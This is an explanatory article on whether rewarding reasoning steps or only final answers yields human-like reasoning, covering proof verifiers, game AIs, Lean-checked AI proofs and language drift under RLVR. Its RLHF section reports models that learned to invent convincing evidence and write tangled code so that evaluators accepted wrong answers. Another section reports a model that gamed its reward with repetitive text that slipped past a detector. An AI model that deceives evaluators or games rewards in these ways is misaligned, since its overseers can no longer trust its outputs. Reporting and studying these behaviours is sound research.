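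Some newer methods give step scores a supporting role. In *P2S*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues work on reading comprehension and medical questions, where a correct answer can be worded in many ways. They show the model the correct answer, have it write several chains of reasoning towards that answer, and keep as a reference the chain that makes the answer most probable. In a new attempt, a step scores well if the reasoning so far makes some later part of the reference more likely. Training uses these scores only when every attempt at a question fails; otherwise, the answers alone decide the reward.

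This scheme involves no people and judges each step against the model's own reasoning. That should keep the model close to its existing habits, which originally came from human text. But if those habits drift, the standard will drift too.

### Checking the checker

Checking the final answer doesn't work when the task is to prove something. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a verifier, a language model that reads a whole proof, lists its faults and scores it. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with small errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a fatally flawed one gets 0. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier was rewarded for matching their scores.

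The verifier could still earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the faults. The team closed this loophole with a second judge, the meta-verifier, trained on mathematicians' ratings of some of the verifier's reports. It checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. After the team added the meta-verifier's marks to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted proof scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier also awarded those quality marks, so they are weaker evidence than new ratings from mathematicians would be.

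The team then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. About three quarters of the reward depended on the verifier's score for the proof, and the rest on how accurately the model had assessed its own work. The model therefore received more reward for admitting a fault than for claiming a flawed proof was correct.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. For each new proof, the team ran the verifier many times and had the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. A proof passed if the meta-verifier confirmed none. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

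With a lot of computation at test time, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores.

A learned verifier can therefore train a model to reason correctly, at least when the developers keep improving the verifier. This is a looser form of process supervision than OpenAI's, since the verifier gives one score to the whole proof. That probably helps, because a verifier that sees the whole proof can recognize when it proves nothing. The scoring guide requires a clear justification for every logical step, but it doesn't require an approach that a person would have taken. The proof writer starts each round as a copy of the newly trained verifier,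 so the two may share habits and both accept a jump that a human reader would want explained.

### When people are the judges

Replacing the reward model with people would not remove the problem. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce what people approve of. The judges in that study rated whole answers instead of steps.

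In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program written by a second model and could run tests on it. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

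People could not rate every answer during training, so the team used substitutes. For the questions, it used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, it rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
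|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them a little more, so they were not being lazy. When the team trained the models on true correctness instead, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

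After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program tested it instead, and the wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. In one example, the program written after training passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the earlier version.

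The models are small and old by current standards, so these error rates are out of date. People with hours to spend would also catch more errors than the time limits allowed. Marking single steps might help too, since each judgement is smaller, but Wen and colleagues did not test that.

### Correct but unfamiliar reasoning

None of these experiments measured whether step scores produce correct reasoning that no person would have used. They recorded accuracy, reward, length and the number of steps. Uesato and colleagues also had people check the reasoning behind right answers, but only for mistakes. Gao and colleagues improved their models with corrected step scores but did not report whether the new solutions used unusual approaches. The mathematicians who graded DeepSeek's proofs could evidently follow them but had no reason to record whether the ideas were familiar.

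The nearest case comes from Cheng and colleagues, who doubled the weight of the step scores while also rewarding right answers. After about 360 updates, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The answer check accepted them, and the reward model did not penalize them because its training data contained nothing similar. Training collapsed within five updates. The team tried withholding the reward from repetitive text, but the model produced other forms of repetition that their detector missed. For a short time, these solutions combined right answers with text that no person would write, but the repetition contributed nothing to the mathematics.

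Training probably finds exploits like repeated sentences first because they take far less ability than constructing a valid argument that nobody has thought of. Small models trained against weak judges are likely to produce such exploits, so the absence of alien proofs here is weak evidence that stronger models would not produce them.

For a direct test, researchers could train a model against a judge that is hard to fool and keep only the solutions that experts confirm as valid. They would show these to mathematicians alongside solutions the model wrote before the training and solutions written by people. Without knowing the source, the mathematicians would say whether they could follow each argument and whether they could imagine having thought of it.

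## What do games and computer-checked proofs show?

Games and computer-checked mathematics come close to such a test because the result of a game or a proof check leaves little room for dispute about correctness. Researchers can then ask separately how familiar a strong move or a correct proof looks to experts. Game programs trained only to win make some moves that experts would not consider, though experts can learn at least some of the ideas behind them. The best-known AI proofs of 2026 mostly combine existing mathematical tools in ways nobody had tried.

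AlphaZero learned from the results of games against itself, which is outcome supervision. Nobody graded its individual moves, so there was no step check. The rules exclude illegal moves, but a legal move can still lose the game, whereas a valid step in a proof never leads from true statements to a false one.

### Agreement with human moves

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started with a network trained to predict the moves of strong amateurs. The network got about 57% of them right. *Wired* reported that when AlphaGo played move 37 of the second game against Lee, it had calculated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would make that move.

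*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives better evidence than a single move can of how common such departures are. It describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned entirely from games against itself. The researchers measured how often the first choice of AlphaGo Zero's network matched the move a professional had played, and compared that rate with the rate for a network trained on human games.

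| Network | Training | Agreement with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks of layers | Imitating human games | 54.3% |
| 20 blocks of layers | 3 days of self-play | 49.0% |
| 40 blocks of layers | 40 days of self-play | 51.3% |

The self-play program overtook the imitator within a day, although it was worse at predicting professionals' moves. Silver and colleagues suggested that the self-play program might be learning a qualitatively different strategy.

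These published figures support only the first half of Gwern's prediction that agreement rises up to about human level and then falls. Agreement rose from almost nothing as the program learned to play, but then appears to level off rather than fall. The 40-block version was far stronger than the 20-block version, yet it agreed with professionals slightly more often. The 40-block version beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals, by 89 games to 11.

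These figures are a crude measure. The larger network may predict everything better, and the figures describe only its first choice before any search. In many positions every competent player would make the same move, so a program could match people more often overall and still play differently from them in the few positions that decide the game.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) studied versions of the chess program saved during training. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games played by these versions and found that AlphaZero learned the value of the pieces first, then king safety, and later which attacks would succeed. A human pupil might learn these in a similar order. But AlphaZero's opening moves developed in the opposite direction from human chess. It began by trying every first move about equally and then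 came to favor fewer of them, while human players started with a strong preference for moving the king's pawn and gradually accepted more alternatives over the past five centuries.

Human Go players have also come to play more like the machines. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. The players made better decisions and more novel moves after AlphaGo appeared. Comparing a machine's moves with human games from before 2016 therefore understates how familiar those moves look to professionals now.

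### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, asked whether strong players could learn something that AlphaZero knew and people didn't. They represented a concept as a direction in the space of the network's activations. In a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a best line of play and some worse ones. The team looked for a vector v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfied

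v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

where z⁺ stands for the activations along the best line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. A vector that passes in many positions picks out something AlphaZero's preferred plans have in common.

They then filtered the candidates for novelty and teachability. To test novelty, they tried to rebuild each vector from patterns in human games and from patterns in AlphaZero's games, and kept it if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it more accurately. To test teachability, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept. They kept the concept if the weaker version then chose better moves in new positions than it did after training on random examples.

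In the final experiment, four top grandmasters solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words, so they had to learn from the positions and moves alone.

The study had only four players, a few dozen puzzles each and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles. It is still decent evidence that experts can learn some unfamiliar ideas. It is weak evidence of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the team had already discarded the concepts that a weaker network couldn't learn. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs from people partly because it doesn't share human assumptions about which features of a position matter most.

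### The strictest step check

Mathematicians can test a proof by writing it in a proof assistant such as Lean, which has a built-in proof checker. Kevin Hartnett, who wrote a history of Lean, says it lets people break a problem into small chunks, solve them separately and put them back together with confidence in each piece.

Here is a short Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
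theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines state the theorem that if a and b are each twice some whole number, so is a + b. The next two lines name those numbers m and n. The last line gives m + n as the number whose double is a + b, and uses `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, to prove it.

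`omega` writes a detailed proof, and Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every inference in it. An error in a proof can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel has a bug, whether a person, a procedure like `omega` or a language model wrote the proof.

No step check is stricter than this, but the kernel doesn't test whether a person would understand the proof or have thought of it. If the last line gave m + n + 7 − 7 instead, a reader would wonder what the 7 was for, but Lean would accept it. Lean would accept the function G in the computer's proof of the binomial identity for the same reason.

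The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends asking about an AI-written Lean proof: does the theorem as stated in Lean mean the same as the theorem in ordinary mathematical language, does Lean compile the code without errors, is that theorem the one the code establishes, and does the proof rely on a bug in the kernel? Computers can answer most of these, but people have to judge whether the formal and informal statements match.

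A readable paper can accompany a Lean proof without describing it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show, in a paper Torres reports on, that the Lean proof of this result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but not the argument in the written proof.

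### AlphaProof and the mathematical olympiad

DeepMind's AlphaProof comes closest to a model trained on a perfect step check. It writes proofs in Lean, and training reinforces the ones that Lean accepts. But researchers also needed an extensive library of advanced mathematics to train models such as AlphaProof, and Lean had one, according to Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths*. People wrote most of the definitions and lemmas in that library.

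At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, after people had translated the questions into Lean. With a fourth solution from DeepMind's geometry program, the combined score reached the silver-medal level. One of AlphaProof's three was the last and hardest problem, which only five of the 609 contestants solved. It concerns functions that obey a certain rule, and asks how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take. AlphaProof needed an example with two values, and found

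f(x) = 2⌈x⌉ − x

where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up to a whole number. If r is whole, f(r) + f(−r) is 0, and otherwise it is 2. For r = 0.5, for example, f(0.5) is 1.5 and f(−0.5) is 0.5.

The function AlphaProof found is hardly alien. Human solvers used its mirror image, which rounds down instead of up, and a reader can check either version in a few minutes. Still, the function is not obvious, and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who helped to mark the solutions, was very impressed that the program could find it. AlphaProof's code is harder to read, with terse lines and one-letter names, but a person could rewrite it without changing the mathematics.

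Olympiad problems are a weak test of unfamiliarity, because people set them knowing that a short solution exists. Open problems are a better one.

### A very "human" disproof

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who raised it in 1946, conjectured that this maximum grows more slowly than n^1.01, or n raised to any other fixed power above 1. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, with no human help once it had the problem. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version of the proof, along with their reactions to it, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*.

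Erdős's own construction used a square grid. The number 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 other grid points at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. A number with more prime factors of the right kind gives more such points.

The grid points can be treated as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Mathematicians know many larger number systems of this sort, whose "degree" measures how much larger they are. Erdős used more and more primes within one system, while the AI kept the primes fixed, used systems of ever higher degree, and then mapped the resulting points onto the plane. This gives at least n^(1+ε) unit distances for some fixed ε. In the human version ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Will Sawin soon raised it to 0.014114 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper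 bound of the unit distance problem*).

Sawin, who contributed to the remarks, explains why people missed this. The natural first attempt is to fix a larger number system and let the region of points grow. That gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so there is no sign that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of increasing the degree, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" which often fails. Thomas Bloom adds that most people working on the problem believed the conjecture and were trying to prove it.

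None of these mathematicians found the ideas strange. Arul Shankar called it "a very 'human' proof", though extremely ingenious. Bloom saw a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's grid. Melanie Matchett Wood thought the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one and they had spent as long on it as they did on the AI's proof.

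Gowers offers a way to make such judgements more precise. Suppose an expert needs a hint of k bits to find a proof and then takes time t to work out the rest. Guessing the hint blindly would mean trying 2ᵏ possibilities, so a rough measure of the proof's difficulty is

2ᵏ + t

For the unit distance problem, the hint "look for a counterexample" might take one bit, or somewhat more because it would surprise people. Another useful hint is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guesses that the whole list is fairly short. He expects a longer list for Guth and Katz's celebrated human proof about distinct distances, which brought several surprising ideas into the subject. He calls this wild speculation, but the measure suits unfamiliar reasoning well. A proof would count as alien if experts could check it but would have needed many hints to find it. If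 Gowers's guesses are right, the AI's disproof was less alien by that standard than Guth and Katz's proof.

Hindsight probably makes the argument look more ordinary than it was. Tsimerman warns that calling a finished proof obvious is always tempting. The experts were also reading a text that people had already revised with Codex, another OpenAI model. Some odd choices survived the revision, though a person might have made similar ones. The AI tripled the degree of its number systems at each stage, although doubling is a little simpler, and it used a delicate balancing argument where a cruder one would have worked. Alon and colleagues say the reason for the tripling is unclear.

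The mathematicians judged the proof, but Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI makes a stronger claim about how the model found it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quotes him as saying that "the model is reasoning like a human would", and that people don't use Lean when they reason. He pointed to the chain of thought OpenAI had released. But according to the article, OpenAI had published a rewritten summary that two experts produced with Codex, not the raw text.

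Shankar found the chain of thought deeply interesting. The model ran quickly through many different ideas, most aimed at a counterexample, and worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. That sounds like a good mathematician with unusual patience. Gowers saw no obvious sign that the model searches less efficiently than people do, but he acknowledged that much more "actual thought" might lie behind each step it presents. So there is strong evidence that the proof is human-like, but much weaker evidence that the model discovered it as a person would.

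In October 2026, OpenAI announced hundreds more results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof used only existing concepts and hidden connections between them. Mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

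### Seventeen million lines

Experts could read those proofs soon after they appeared. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis says that all the "nontrivial" zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would tightly limit how irregularly the primes can be spread. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without a paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean than people have ever written.

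Checking the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the Mathlib statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

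Working out the ideas is taking longer. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results, all announced that day, by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a human-readable proof about the Euler equations for fluids. Next was a Navier–Stokes proof with a clear general strategy but a paper that still needed work. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last. Tao's first impression was that it used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a large web of results and conjectures linking number theory to symmetry.

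Other early readers recognise the proof's parts. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, describes one hard estimate, a bound on sums over primes, and two well-understood transformations that turn it into the statement about zeros.

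The unfamiliar part is in the hard estimate. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of Alpöge's announcement, which says the argument descends from one Stepanov used for a related problem. Stepanov's method needs a kind of multiplicity that is hard to find in the whole numbers. To imitate it, Claude suggested a chain of theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another. Theta lifts are a standard tool, but for a sum of length X, Claude proposed about √X of them in a row, or about a thousand for a sum of length one million. Alpöge thought this line alone would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

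This is probably the best candidate so far for an alien move in a checked proof. But Alpöge had guided Claude to the general approach, and once he saw the suggestion, he asked what else the length could have been. Like the unit distance disproof, the move takes a known operation much further than people were inclined to.

The proof's length of 17 million lines is poor evidence of alien reasoning. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge had let the length grow partly as a joke and expected most of it to prove unnecessary. Within five days, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, making it more than 200 times shorter. An edition meant for reading has 300,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) confirms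 that the 76,000-line version proves exactly the same theorems as the original.

Other Lean projects make the same point:

| What the Lean code establishes | Lines | How familiar the argument is |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | 14,831 | Known tools, unexpected combination |
| Riemann hypothesis, compact edition | 76,000 | Known tools, at least one startling use |
| Riemann hypothesis, original | 17 million | The same |
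| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | Based on a human proof from the 1990s |
| Riemann hypothesis for zeros up to height 10⁸ | 240 million | A routine check at enormous scale |

The first figure comes from *Beyond the Library* (2026), which takes two older theorems as given. The Fermat figure is from The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, where the mathematician with a grant to do the same work says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the last project, admired its engineering but said the result "was never in doubt".

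The short version still does not explain the proof. Michael Rubinstein, with help from three AI models, has written a 265-page guide that aims to present the argument in the style of classical number theory. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright, so readers have to rely on the Lean code at the difficult points. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, published by Plus Maths, reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof. Their judgement of its ideas may well change as they read more of it.

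Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. The comparison fits the shock of the result better than it fits most of the mathematics, which specialists could at least recognise. The long chain of theta lifts more closely resembles Move 37.

### Checked but not understood

Philosophers have argued about proofs like this since the 1970s. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ in colour. A computer checked more than a thousand cases, too many for anyone to check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, objected that a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can follow it from beginning to end. He thought that anyone who accepted the theorem was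 relying partly on a computer experiment.

Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, whose results are so reliable that people begin to accept them on his word. In their papers, they write "Simon says" in place of a proof. Tymoczko asked how appealing to a computer differs from appealing to Simon. He answered that people have good evidence that computers are reliable, but that this evidence is empirical, unlike the reasons given in a traditional proof.

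Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveyability isn't part of what makes it a proof. Lean strengthens his case. In 1976 mathematicians had to trust a program written for one problem, whereas anyone with enough computing power can now rerun several independent checkers on the Riemann proof, which leaves very little doubt that the theorem is true.

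Tymoczko's worry remains in a different form. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs have a special status because people can, in principle, check them without trusting anyone. They want proofs to be intelligible and shareable as well as correct. A mathematician who knew only that the kernel had accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would know that the hypothesis holds, but couldn't explain why or say which parts of the argument would work on another problem.

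That loss can affect later research. Tao (2026) warned in September that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem might spoil it as a source of further advances. The answer has little direct use in weather forecasting or engineering, so much of the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop to solve it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, discusses the complaint that proofs were always a stand-in for understanding and lose that role once machines can produce them without it. He proposes giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation", which would supply what is missing from the line introducing G.

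An argument can be entirely human and still be too complicated for its own author to keep track of. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, finished a proof so convoluted that he wasn't sure it was right and doubted he could rebuild it in his head, so he turned to Lean for help (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

People often come to understand a result once they know it is true and have a proof to study. This took days for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and experts had a shorter unit distance argument within weeks. But understanding may not always follow. In the half century since Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem, mathematicians have cut the number of cases to 633 and checked the whole argument in a proof assistant. They still have no proof that a person could work through without a computer.

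## How far does reasoning drift when only the answer is rewarded?

A proof checker verifies every line of a Lean proof, but reasoning models are usually trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks only the final answer. In principle, the text leading to that answer can drift any distance from human language. In experiments with small models, it drifted only a little, and only in models that had to learn something they couldn't already do.

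Both findings come from *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, which Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller of Saarland University released in October 2026. They compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions.

### Measuring the distance from human language

Language drift occurs when a model's written reasoning moves away from ordinary human language. Sullivan and Koller study wording that is new but coherent, and exclude failures that resemble reward hacking, such as endless repetition. They measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities.

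For each solution a person might write, divide the probability that a person writes it by the probability that the model does, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the solutions people write, with common solutions counting for more than rare ones:

D(P‖π) = Σ P(z, y) × ln( P(z, y) / π(z, y) )

Here z is a chain of thought, y is the answer after it, P is the human probability, and π is the model's. A model's language drift is the average of D over the problems people pose, measured in nats. It is zero only if the model writes every solution exactly as often as people do.

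Suppose nine in ten people solve the face-mask problem by first working out how many masks Tyrion uses in a day, and one in ten by first counting his outings over the two days. A model that uses each method half the time has a drift of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

The average is over human solutions, so drift is large when a model almost never writes something that people do write. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio grows without limit as the model's probability approaches zero. Odd text from the model increases drift only indirectly, by leaving less probability for ordinary text. The definition also covers the answer, so a model can drift without changing its reasoning.

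Nobody knows P for real human language. Sullivan and Koller treat it as fixed but unknown, which is enough for their proofs.

### What the theorems establish

The theorems apply to an idealised form of training. An RLVR run is any series of models whose average reward never falls, and a fine-tuning run is any series of models that never get worse at predicting the worked solutions. Sullivan and Koller also assume that every text up to some maximum length has at least a tiny probability of coming from a person.

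The first result is a proof that RLVR permits unlimited drift. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always gives the right answer, but only after writing the chain of thought people are least likely to write. Mixing more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, but it makes every other chain of thought that people might write vanishingly rare, so drift grows without limit.

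The argument holds without the strange text. If the imagined model always wrote the most common human solution, it would still never write any of the others, and drift would still be unlimited. By this definition, a model can therefore drift a long way just by settling into one ordinary style.

Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, limits drift to a finite amount. A model that almost stopped writing one kind of solution in the data would become much worse at predicting the data, and the definition of a fine-tuning run excludes that. In the face-mask example, if the worked solutions use the two methods in the human proportions and the model starts by using each half the time, its drift can never exceed the initial 0.37 nats. The limit may be large in other cases, and Sullivan and Koller note that a particular fine-tuning run can drift further than a particular RLVR run.

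The third theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the expected reward. A model with the highest possible reward never gives a wrong answer. People sometimes do, so this perfect model has infinite drift. Mixing a little of the perfect model into the best model under some cap increases the reward, so the mixture must exceed the cap. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers at the frontier may have to give up some performance to keep reasoning monitorable, meaning an observer can tell from it what the model is doing.

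### Better answers after the same words

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem, because a model can satisfy the theorem without changing a word of its reasoning. Suppose 5% of people slip when writing down the final answer to the face-mask problem. A model that reasons exactly as they do but slips once in 10,000 attempts has a drift of about 0.26 nats. If it slips once in a million attempts, its drift is about 0.49 nats. Drift goes to infinity as the errors disappear, but a cap of 0.3 nats would barely reduce this model's accuracy and would be no guide to how readable its reasoning is.

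Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they argue that this is still language drift. Their example is a problem that people usually get wrong. If a model wrote the usual faulty reasoning and then the right answer, its words could no longer mean what they mean to us.

That is fair, but such a model could also reason like the few people who succeed. On the olympiad problem that only five of 609 contestants solved, a model that wrote solutions like theirs 99.9% of the time would have a drift of about 6.8 nats, even though every line could have come from a contestant. The reply is strongest for problems nobody has solved.

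Sullivan and Koller did not test the third theorem, and they say the steepness of the trade-off probably depends on the task. The nearest practical test is in *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), where Li, Zhou and colleagues penalised drift from the starting model instead of from human language. They applied the penalty only to problems the model already solved in at least six of eight attempts. With the penalty, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote correct database queries 60.4% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 58.5% under a standard RLVR method without it.

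So the cap did not reduce accuracy there. But when Li and colleagues extended a closely related penalty to every training problem, accuracy fell from 62.8% with the selective version to 57.4%. They attribute the drop partly to how they chose reference solutions for problems the model rarely solved. A theoretical analysis, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), also concludes that such a penalty preserves variety but reduces training accuracy, and that it may hinder learning when the starting model is weak.

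Restricting the language of the reasoning can also lower accuracy. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes models that start by reasoning in a less common language and drift during RLVR towards the language that dominated their original training data, especially on harder problems. Rewarding the models for staying in the right language reduced the gain in accuracy by as much as 30%, and DeepSeek also lost some performance with a similar reward. It isn't clear that switching languages counts as drift from human language, though, because bilingual people also mix languages, as Sullivan and Koller point out.

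### What happened in training

Sullivan and Koller used three small models that had been trained only to predict text: Llama and Gemma models with about 1 billion parameters each and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. They trained each on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by RLVR and by supervised fine-tuning. After choosing the best settings, they ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all. The easy problems stood in for frontier problems because Llama and Gemma could barely solve them at first and worked solutions were available.

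Since the researchers couldn't measure drift directly, they measured legibility. They cut each chain of thought at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 90%. Three small chat models, with between 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, then guessed the answer from each fragment. The small models didn't receive the question, so they couldn't solve the problem independently of the fragment. A guess counted as a success if it matched the answer given by the model that wrote the chain of thought, even if that answer was wrong.

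The legibility rows below give the area under the curve of differences between the two methods. A negative number means the readers followed the RLVR text less well.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first answer given | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Accuracy before training, last answer given | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
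| Legibility to chat models, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility to chat models, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Legibility to other runs, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The untrained models have two accuracy figures because, after answering a question, they would make up another and answer that too, and the scoring program took the last answer it found. Qwen was often right the first time, so about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma were seldom right the first time, so they had to learn more than when to stop.

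Sullivan and Koller think this explains the results. They expect RLVR to strengthen a model's existing behaviour when that is enough, which agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning keeps a model near its starting point. They think new ways of writing should appear, as a side effect, only when a model has to discover new behaviour. The results fit this explanation, but they come from three models on one dataset, and Qwen was also much better at the problems than the other two.

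The drift was mild. In one problem, a dog groomer charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. After fine-tuning, Llama subtracted $30 from $100. After RLVR, it wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100", worked out a discounted price for the dog, and gave that as the cost of the grooming. Elsewhere it restated the known quantities in stiff, repetitive sentences. Gemma wrote "Chicken sausages are 38" twice in a row. A person can follow all of this, and Sullivan and Koller say it is far from the illegible text that some deployed models produce.

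They also tested whether the models used their written reasoning. When they replaced a chain of thought with one of similar length from another problem, the model's original answer became less likely in every run. The odd phrasing was therefore part of the text the model used to reach its answer, not something added after it had settled on one.

### How much the reading test can show

Small models did all the reading, so the test may have picked up difficulties that a person wouldn't have. The method comes partly from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026), in which small models finished problems from part of a larger model's reasoning. The paper ranked 12 reasoning models by how useful their text was to the small ones. The rankings from two readers had a correlation of about 0.90, and a somewhat larger reader produced a broadly similar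 ranking. The choice of small reader therefore probably matters little, but these results don't show whether people would rank the models the same way.

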